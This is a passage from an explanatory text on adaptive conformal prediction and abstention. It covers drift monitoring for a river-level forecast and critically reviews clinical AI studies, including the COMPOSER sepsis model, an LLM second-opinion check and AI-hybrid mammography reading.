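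A method can have low regret and still give unhelpful predictions. Liang and colleagues point out that a forecaster could divide all possible levels into thin strips and report the lowest 90% of each. These pieces would contain almost any smoothly distributed outcome about 90% of the time without using any data, so part of their analysis limits the number of separate intervals in a prediction. Regret also averages over the inputs at each step, so a method with low regret can still miss on most storm days.

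Strict control of average coverage can make individual intervals worse. On stable data, it would be best to leave the working level fixed, but a γ of 0.02 makes it fluctuate around 0.1 with a standard deviation of about 0.03. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows when this harm is unavoidable. Intervals with exactly 90% coverage every day would miss an average of 100 times in 1,000 days, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 9.5. A method that keeps the count closer to 100 than chance would has to deliberately make some intervals too wide or too narrow.

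Gui and colleagues proved that a method can limit how far average coverage deviates from its target on any data and still match the rate at which split conformal prediction's coverage errors add up on stable data. This holds if the permitted deviation shrinks no faster than 1/√T. If it shrinks faster, the method's errors on stable data must add up faster too. Their algorithm uses split conformal prediction unless the number of misses would then break the limit. For most users, keeping misses within a limit is a better aim than forcing the count to be exact.

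### Recomputing old errors

Adaptive conformal inference usually leaves old errors in the calibration set unchanged, even after the model has been trained on newer data. In *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, Jun and Ohn (2026) recompute every error in a recent window with the current model. To avoid understating the errors, they calculate each prediction as if that case had been left out of the training data.

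This normally means retraining the model once per case, but for some models a formula gives the same result:

error without case i = (Yᵢ − fitted value) / (1 − Sᵢᵢ),

where Sᵢᵢ measures how strongly a case's own outcome affects its fitted value. An apparent error of 0.3 m with Sᵢᵢ = 0.25 becomes 0.4 m. The working level still follows an adaptive rule, so the long-run guarantee remains.

Jun and Ohn simulated 1,000 steps with an abrupt change after step 250 and repeated this 50 times. The table shows average results for 90% intervals with the update rule of Gibbs and Candès.

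| Method | Coverage, linear data | Width | Coverage, nonlinear data | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors recomputed | 90.5% | 2.89 | 90.3% | 2.13 |
| Same type of model, old errors kept | 95.5% | 4.13 | 93.7% | 2.63 |
| Adaptive rule-based model, old errors kept | 95.8% | 3.86 | 91.6% | 2.75 |

Recomputing the errors instead of keeping the old ones made the intervals 30% narrower on the linear data and 19% narrower on the nonlinear data. The method also recovered faster on crime data sorted to create a shift, on electricity prices, and on AIG's stock price around the 2008 crisis. Its coverage stayed nearly constant when conditions changed, while the other methods' coverage dropped sharply.

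The formula works for kernel ridge regression and similar models, but not for neural networks in general. Computing time and memory grow with the square of the window's length, which the user has to choose. According to Jun and Ohn, very wide intervals with too much coverage may mean the window contains outdated cases, while unstable coverage may mean the window is too short.

### Resetting the calibration set when drift appears

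Liang and colleagues reset the calibration set when the misses give clear evidence of drift. For every possible starting day in the current period, their algorithm calculates

|number of successes − 0.9 × number of days| / √(number of days).

If any of these values exceeds a limit, the algorithm discards the old calibration errors and starts again. Checking every starting day prevents a run of too few misses from hiding a later run of too many. Between resets, the algorithm recalculates the threshold after periods that are each three times as long as the last, so the threshold becomes more stable as evidence accumulates.

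With N abrupt changes over T steps, regret grows roughly in proportion to √((N + 1)T). Liang and colleagues proved that no method that sets thresholds on a fixed score can do substantially better in the worst case.

They compared the new algorithm with adaptive conformal inference in simulations of 10,000 steps. The noise jumped twice in one setting and grew gradually in another, the average outcome rose steadily in a third, and nothing changed in the fourth. The best step size for adaptive conformal inference differed between settings. Large step sizes followed the changes quickly but added regret when conditions were stable, and small ones reacted too slowly. The new algorithm performed about as well as the best step size in each setting, without needing information about which setting it was in.

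It may be too slow for a daily river forecast. The simulations used a limit of 4, and exceeding it takes at least 20 misses in a row. If the miss rate rose from 10% to 30%, the value would grow roughly as 0.2 × √(number of days) and reach 4 only after about 400 days. The theory also assumes independent data, but river levels on consecutive days are closely related.

### Outcomes that arrive late

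The outcome of a ten-day forecast is known only ten days later, and by then the forecaster has issued several more. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* warns that this delay can make the adjustments overshoot. If five misses from one storm arrive together and each lowers the working level by 0.018, the level falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The paper's remedy is to average outcomes that arrive together and make one update, which would lower the level only to 0.082.

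Another solution is to run separate copies of the method. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) suggests using n copies in turn for delays of up to n steps. El Halabi and Brandt (2026) show in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* that one natural way to delay the updates already works like this. With a ten-day delay, it amounts to ten sequences that each update every ten days. Each sequence can have up to 6 excess misses, so the maximum number of misses in 1,000 days rises from 106 to 160. The method in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) instead updates a single level whenever an outcome arrives, and the constants in its guarantee also grow in proportion to the longest permitted delay.

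Whether a late outcome is still useful depends on how long conditions persist. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the time over which past errors remain informative. A ten-day delay gives a ratio of 0.2 if errors remain related for 50 days, and 5 if they remain related for two. In their simulations, the ratio explained performance well when errors were correlated over time. It explained performance less well when only the size of the errors was correlated, or when conditions switched between distinct states.

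### Monitoring and triggers

None of these methods removes the need to watch the model in use. Before relying on it, the forecaster should record the usual miss rate on each side, the interval widths, the share of withheld predictions and the range of inputs on held-out cases. Monitoring then consists of four steps:

1. Save every forecast with its interval, the date its outcome is due, and whether anyone withheld it.
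2. Compare new inputs, widths and abstentions with the reference values. This requires no outcomes, so it gives the earliest warning.
3. Once all the outcomes for a period are in, count the misses above and below the intervals. Count storm days separately, and keep withheld predictions apart from those the crew used.
4. Compare the counts with triggers set in advance.

Waiting for complete outcomes in step 3 matters because early outcomes can be unrepresentative. A hospital that predicts death within 30 days learns of each death when it happens but can confirm survival only on day 30. If it counted outcomes as they arrived, it would overestimate the death rate.

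If 90% intervals work as intended and the days are independent, 17 or more misses in 100 days occur about 2% of the time, and 20 or more about 0.2% of the time. Five or more misses in 15 storms occur about 1% of the time. These numbers suggest the following triggers for the levee:

| Signal | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs differ from calibration inputs, but misses are normal | Change in inputs | Reweight the calibration cases |
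| 17 to 19 misses in 100 days, on both sides | Larger errors than before | Recalibrate on recent cases |
| 17 to 19 misses in 100 days, almost all on one side | Change in the relation between inputs and peaks | Retrain, then recalibrate |
| 20 or more misses in 100 days, or 5 or more in 15 storms | Model no longer fits current conditions | Suspend the forecasts and use the fallback |
| Inputs outside the calibration range, or infinite intervals | Too little relevant data | Withhold the affected forecasts |

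Several misses in one long flood may have a single cause, so the forecaster should check how many separate events the misses came from. A faulty gauge can also produce any of these signals, and retraining on its readings would make the model worse.

Recalibration changes only the width of the intervals. After builders narrow the floodplain and peaks rise by 0.4 m, recalibration could restore 90% coverage by widening the intervals from ±0.6 m to ±0.87 m. Retraining could correct the forecast itself, from 4.2 m to 4.6 m, and keep the interval at ±0.6 m. But retraining requires data from enough new floods, so the crew may need the wider intervals in the meantime.

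Adaptive intervals can hide drift by widening until the miss rate returns to 10%, so the working level also needs checking. If it stays near 0.02, the method needs intervals calculated for 98% coverage to get 90%, and the model probably needs retraining. A rise in abstentions can also hide drift, because the miss rate among the remaining forecasts may look normal. During a suspension, the model should keep running in the background so that the forecaster can collect new errors for recalibration and test the corrected intervals on later peaks before the crew uses them again.

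## What happens to withheld predictions in hospitals

Withholding a prediction helps a patient only if what replaces it is better. Studies of sepsis (a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs) and breast cancer screening give some idea of what happens in practice.

### How COMPOSER recognizes unfamiliar patients

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) introduces COMPOSER, a neural network that estimates every hour whether a hospital patient is about to develop sepsis. It is designed to warn doctors 4 to 48 hours before they suspect the condition. Sepsis models often raise false alarms, especially when a hospital's patients or records differ from those in the training data. COMPOSER labels unfamiliar cases "indeterminate" and gives them no risk score.

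The network first reduces the influence of old measurements. It multiplies each one by

2 / (1 + exp(α²δ/24)),

where δ is the number of hours since the measurement and α is a setting that the network learns. The factor is 1 for a new measurement and, with α = 1, 0.54 for one that is a day old. The measurements are on a scale where zero is the average, so this pulls old readings toward the average. The network then compresses everything it has about the patient into a short list of numbers.

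To decide whether the patient is familiar, COMPOSER compares this list with two stored sets of past cases, one with sepsis and one without. For each set, it calculates the share of cases that are at least as unusual as the new one. Suppose each set contains 1,000 cases, and 30 of the sepsis cases and 20 of the others are at least as unusual as the new patient. The shares are 3% and 2%, and COMPOSER withholds the prediction because neither is above 5%.

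This test measures how closely a patient resembles past patients and does not use the width of a prediction interval. A patient who resembles past patients gets a score even when their risk is close to 50% and the outcome is very uncertain. A patient with many missing laboratory results may get no score, even if the network would have predicted a low risk with confidence.

Shashikumar and colleagues selected COMPOSER's stored cases by how complete their data were and how well the network predicted them, so many ordinary patients look unusual by comparison. If the stored cases were a random sample of past patients, COMPOSER would withhold at most about 5% of predictions for similar new patients.

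### The 2021 validation

Shashikumar and colleagues used records of 515,720 patients from intensive care units and emergency departments at two US medical centers. They trained COMPOSER on about 93,000 patients and tested it on the rest. COMPOSER withheld 14 to 25% of its hourly predictions, depending on the group of patients. In intensive care, it withheld 12 to 14% of predictions in the hours when it should have warned of sepsis and 25 to 28% in other hours. Both shares were lower in the emergency departments. Typically, about 1% of patients with sepsis had every prediction withheld in the hours when a warning would have been useful.

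The table compares COMPOSER with a plain neural network at the second hospital, which had supplied no training data.

| Unit and model | False alarms per patient-hour | Hours without sepsis correctly classified | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, plain network | 0.296 | 67.0% | 23.0% |
| Intensive care, COMPOSER | 0.043 | 90.7% | 24.3% |
| Emergency, plain network | 0.172 | 82.1% | 13.0% |
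| Emergency, COMPOSER | 0.038 | 94.7% | 13.4% |

False alarms fell by 86% in intensive care and 78% in the emergency department. In a 20-bed intensive care unit, this would cut false alarms from about six an hour to fewer than one.

The last column is hard to reconcile with the others. If 23% of the plain network's alarms in intensive care were correct, it would have raised 8.8 correct alarms per 100 patient-hours, but a warning was due in only about 3 of every 100 hours. The columns must therefore count alarms in different ways.

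The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of abstention, because the plain network lacked both abstention and COMPOSER's treatment of old measurements. In intensive care, the share of sepsis-free hours with a false alarm fell by 23.7 percentage points. Abstention alone could explain this drop only if at least 85% of the withheld predictions for those hours would have been false alarms.

In intensive care at the first hospital, COMPOSER also raised 78% fewer false alarms than a commercial model from Epic, a medical records company. In the emergency department there, the two models had almost the same false alarm rate, 0.047 per patient-hour for COMPOSER and 0.050 for Epic's model, although COMPOSER's alarms came earlier.

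Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledged that it was not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. They suggested separating indeterminate cases with high risk scores from those with many missing measurements, for which a nurse could order new tests. They also proposed monitoring the share of indeterminate cases as a sign of drift.

### Fewer deaths after COMPOSER's introduction

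UC San Diego Health introduced COMPOSER in two emergency departments in December 2022. When a patient's score exceeded the threshold, the nurse who opened the patient's record saw an alert with the main reasons for it. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared the 5,065 patients with sepsis in the 705 days before the launch with the 1,152 in the 145 days after it.

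After the launch, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. A statistical model accounting for season, patients' ages, other illnesses and earlier trends predicted that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER. The difference is 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), a relative reduction of 17%. It corresponds to 22 deaths avoided, with a plausible range of about 3 to 40.

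More than half of this estimated benefit depends on the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. Actual mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 points. A rise was plausible, since the period after the launch ran from December to April and sepsis outcomes tend to be worse in winter. But the study didn't compare these results with a hospital that lacked COMPOSER over the same months, so it couldn't confirm that mortality would have risen. Mortality fell significantly at one of the two hospitals and did not change significantly at the other.

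Better treatment may explain the result. The share of patients who received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments was 53.4%, compared with a predicted 48.4%. Nurses chose to notify a doctor immediately for over half of the alerts, and these patients received antibiotics sooner. The alerts were also rare enough to take seriously, at 1.65 per nurse per month.

Abstention may have helped by keeping the number of alerts low, but we cannot tell from the study how much it contributed. Every patient after the launch had the version of COMPOSER that withholds predictions, so there was no comparison group with a prediction every hour. Staff also received training and feedback on sepsis care along with the alerts, which could have reduced mortality on their own. According to *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?*, the team had also run the model for nine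 months without showing its results to staff, to learn when it worked and when it failed.

The study also included only patients who had sepsis, so it did not measure whether abstention spared other patients unnecessary antibiotics. It did not report separately on patients whose predictions COMPOSER withheld. COMPOSER sends no alert without a score, so these patients received ordinary care. Boussina and colleagues called for randomized trials. To measure the effect of abstention, such a trial would have to compare COMPOSER with and without it, after the same staff training.

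### Asking a language model about uncertain cases

A later version of COMPOSER uses a language model to check some of its predictions. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, applied this check to risk scores between 0.5 and 0.75, where false alarms were common. Higher scores trigger an alert immediately. The new version still gives no prediction for indeterminate cases, which are a separate group.

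For a score in the uncertain range, the system works in three steps:

1. A language model searches the patient's clinical notes for signs such as fever, low blood pressure or a suspected bacterial infection. It answers yes or no for each sign three times, and the system uses the majority answer.
2. A separate calculator uses these answers to rank 19 possible conditions by probability, including severe sepsis and illnesses that resemble it, such as heart failure.
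3. The system raises an alert if severe sepsis is among the five most likely conditions and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

The researchers tested the system on past emergency patients and then on 754 new ones. Both groups included only patients with at least one COMPOSER score above 0.5.

| Patients and system | Sepsis cases detected | Share of alerts that were correct | False alarms per patient-hour |
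|---|---|---|---|
| Past, COMPOSER alone | 72.9% | 22.6% | 0.037 |
| Past, with language model | 72.1% | 52.9% | 0.0087 |
| New, COMPOSER alone | 70.8% | 25.1% | 0.034 |
| New, with language model | 70.8% | 58.2% | 0.0086 |

The second opinion removed about three quarters of the false alarms and hardly changed the share of sepsis cases detected. The system did much worse when the researchers asked the language model directly whether the patient had sepsis. It then detected 34.4% of cases, and 35.1% of its alerts were correct.

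However, the scoring rules favored the new system. An alert for a patient with sepsis counted as correct if severe sepsis was among the five most likely conditions, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if severe sepsis was ranked first. A nurse could therefore receive an unnecessary alert that the study did not count as false, so the true reduction in false alerts was probably smaller.

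Some of the false alarms may still have been useful. Two doctors who co-wrote the study reviewed 50 of them and agreed that there had been reason to suspect a bacterial infection in 31.

The system ran in silent mode, so nurses never saw its alerts, and the study does not show how the alerts would affect patients' outcomes. The language model also had to answer yes or no, so it could not express doubt about an ambiguous note. DeBonis reports in *Can AI Say "I Don't Know"?* that language models generally do not express uncertainty by default, although some interventions can help.

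Two later studies by overlapping teams addressed other questions. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* (2024) used COMPOSER's scores to divide patients into those with probable sepsis and those with possible sepsis. UC San Diego Health's *Study* (2026) describes language models that check whether doctors followed national guidelines for sepsis care and send the doctors feedback. Three of its researchers, who also worked on the mortality study, cofounded the digital health company Clairyon and own shares in it.

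### Breast screening in which AI decides only when confident

In the Dutch breast screening program, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a strategy in which AI replaces both radiologists when its confidence is high. Sarah Verboom and colleagues tested the strategy on 41,469 past exams, using half to set the thresholds and the other half to evaluate it.

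The AI system estimates the probability of cancer and the uncertainty of that estimate. The best measure of uncertainty was the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region of the image. Entropy is highest when that probability is 50% and falls toward zero as the probability approaches 0 or 100%. If the entropy is low, the system decides alone whether to recall the woman for further tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the exam as usual.

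The system decided 38% of exams alone. The recall rate was 23.6 per 1,000 exams, compared with 23.9 when radiologists read every exam, and the cancer detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000 instead of 6.7. The system was also more accurate on the exams it decided, with a 96% chance of ranking an exam with cancer above one without, compared with 87% on the uncertain exams.

Among the exams it decided, the system missed one cancer that the radiologists had found, though the first of the two radiologists had also missed it. This is encouraging, but the test half contained only about 166 cancers found at screening, too few to rule out a small increase in missed cancers.

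The study also used readings that radiologists had made during their normal work. They might read differently if they saw only the difficult exams. *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* notes that the data came from a single screening unit and one manufacturer's mammography systems. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the figures would differ in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each exam.

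Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain result, so the benefits and risks of AI-only reading would not be spread evenly among women. AI would have recalled about 19% of the recalled women without a radiologist reading their mammograms. Verboom wrote that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggested that radiologists could also review the exams that AI flags for recall.

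A different approach leaves every decision to the radiologist but shows which AI results are reliable. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system that labels each AI result as a reliable positive, a reliable negative or uncertain. For uncertain results, the system advises radiologists to rely on their own judgment. It comes from *Uncertainty-aware AI guidance improves mammography screening interpretation*, an abstract by Kim, Kim, Bahl and Do presented at the RSNA conference that ended on December 3, 2026.

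| Reading method | Cancers detected | Negative results that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| With standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| With AI that reports its reliability | 95.0% | 94.6% |

Hall's article gives the highest detection rate as 95% in the text but 93% in the summary. The study found no statistically significant differences in the share of healthy women correctly classified, the share of positive results that were correct, or overall accuracy (AUROC).

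The low shares of correct negative results imply that roughly half of the test cases were cancers. In the Dutch data, fewer than 1% of exams involved cancer. At that rate, well over 99% of negative results would be correct even for radiologists working alone, so the large improvement in the last column would almost disappear. The increase in detection could still matter, but radiologists may read exams differently when cancer is rare. Bahl called for larger studies and tests in more varied populations.

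### How people respond to displayed uncertainty

Showing people a model's uncertainty can help them with tasks outside medicine. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Cresswell and colleagues ran a randomized trial in which people labeled images and text with help from a model's prediction sets. Participants were more accurate with conformal sets, which contain more options when the model is less certain, than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage. Since coverage was equal, the benefit seems to have come from the sets' varying size. The tasks were very different from diagnosis, where the clinician may know much more than the model.

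A simpler signal may also work. Shashikumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which a message about unusual cases helped users detect and correct a model's mistakes. This supports telling staff when a patient is indeterminate, instead of just withholding the alert.

Wrong AI predictions can make experienced radiologists detect fewer cancers. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study in which radiologists read 60 mammograms with and without AI. The AI system had missed the cancer in 14 of them. In those cases, the radiologists' sensitivity was 32% higher without AI than with it.

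The researchers considered this consistent with automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they recommended developers prioritize avoiding missed cancers, because radiologists may dismiss false alarms. They also warned against adding more prompts, which were associated with longer reading times.

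The study did not test displayed uncertainty, but it suggests when withholding predictions would help. If the AI system had withheld its result for most of the cancers it missed, radiologists might have found more of them. Labeling a wrong result "reliable" could make radiologists even less likely to question it. A trial of displayed uncertainty should therefore report results separately for cases where the model was confident and wrong.

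### What a referral is worth

The benefit of a referral depends on how often the reviewer and the model are wrong about the same withheld cases:

errors avoided = number of referrals × (model's error rate − reviewers' error rate).

Suppose a model makes 80 errors in 1,000 cases, and the hospital withholds 150 predictions that include 40 of those errors. The model is wrong in 26.7% (40/150) of the withheld cases. The other 850 predictions still include 40 errors, which reviewing the withheld cases won't correct.

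| Reviewers' error rate on withheld cases | Reviewers' errors | Total errors | Change from using the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 55 | 25 fewer |
| 20% | 30 | 70 | 10 fewer |
| 26.7% | 40 | 80 | None |
| 30% | 45 | 85 | 5 more |

If reviewers are wrong in 20% of the withheld cases, the hospital needs 15 reviews to avoid one error. At ten minutes each, those reviews take two and a half hours, which may be worthwhile for cancer but not for a minor complaint. If the reviewers' error rate is above 26.7%, referrals increase errors as well as the workload.

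Reporting only the error rate among accepted predictions would hide the reviewers' mistakes on withheld cases. That rate falls from 8% to 4.7% (40 of 850) even if the reviewers get every withheld case wrong.

A reviewer's average error rate can also mislead, because the cases that are hard for a model may be hard for people too. In *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Verboom told Allegretto that radiologists also made more mistakes on the exams for which the AI system's predictions were uncertain. In the example, reviewers who are wrong in 10% of all cases could still be wrong in 30% of the withheld ones, and referring those cases would then do harm.

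Referral can still be better than using either the model or the reviewers for every case. Suppose the reviewers would make 75 errors if they handled all 1,000 cases, 30 in the withheld cases and 45 in the others. The model would make 80 errors, with 40 in each group. If the reviewers handle the withheld cases and the model handles the others, the total is 70 errors. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) similarly concludes that in mammography, AI that decides the clearest cases can improve results even if it is no better than the radiologist overall. But when AI is much better than the radiologist, using it for every case may be better than any division of the work.

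Whether reviewers see the withheld prediction also matters. If seeing it raised their error rate from 20% to 28%, they would make 42 errors instead of 30, bringing the total to 82, slightly more than with no referrals. A hospital could avoid this by asking reviewers to record their own judgment before showing them the prediction.

Referring withheld cases to reviewers can reduce the number of errors and still do more harm, because some errors are much worse than others. Suppose the model's 40 errors in the withheld cases are 10 missed cancers and 30 false alarms, while the reviewers' 30 errors are 15 missed cancers and 15 false alarms. Referral results in 10 fewer errors but 5 more missed cancers. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a missed cancer as a loss of 10, the total loss rises from 130 to 165.

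A hospital can estimate the value of referral by running the model in the background on withheld cases and comparing its predictions with the reviewers' decisions once the outcomes are known. In the example, 150 cases would not be enough. The error rates of 26.7% and 20% differ by 6.7 percentage points, and the standard error of that difference is about 5 points if the model and the reviewers make their errors independently. The hospital would need roughly 600 withheld cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

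The same comparison applies when no reviewer is involved. A patient COMPOSER labels indeterminate gets ordinary care without a prediction, so the hospital would need to know how often staff recognize sepsis in time without an alert. If they usually recognize it late, a nurse's examination or a repeated blood test might be better than only withholding the prediction.
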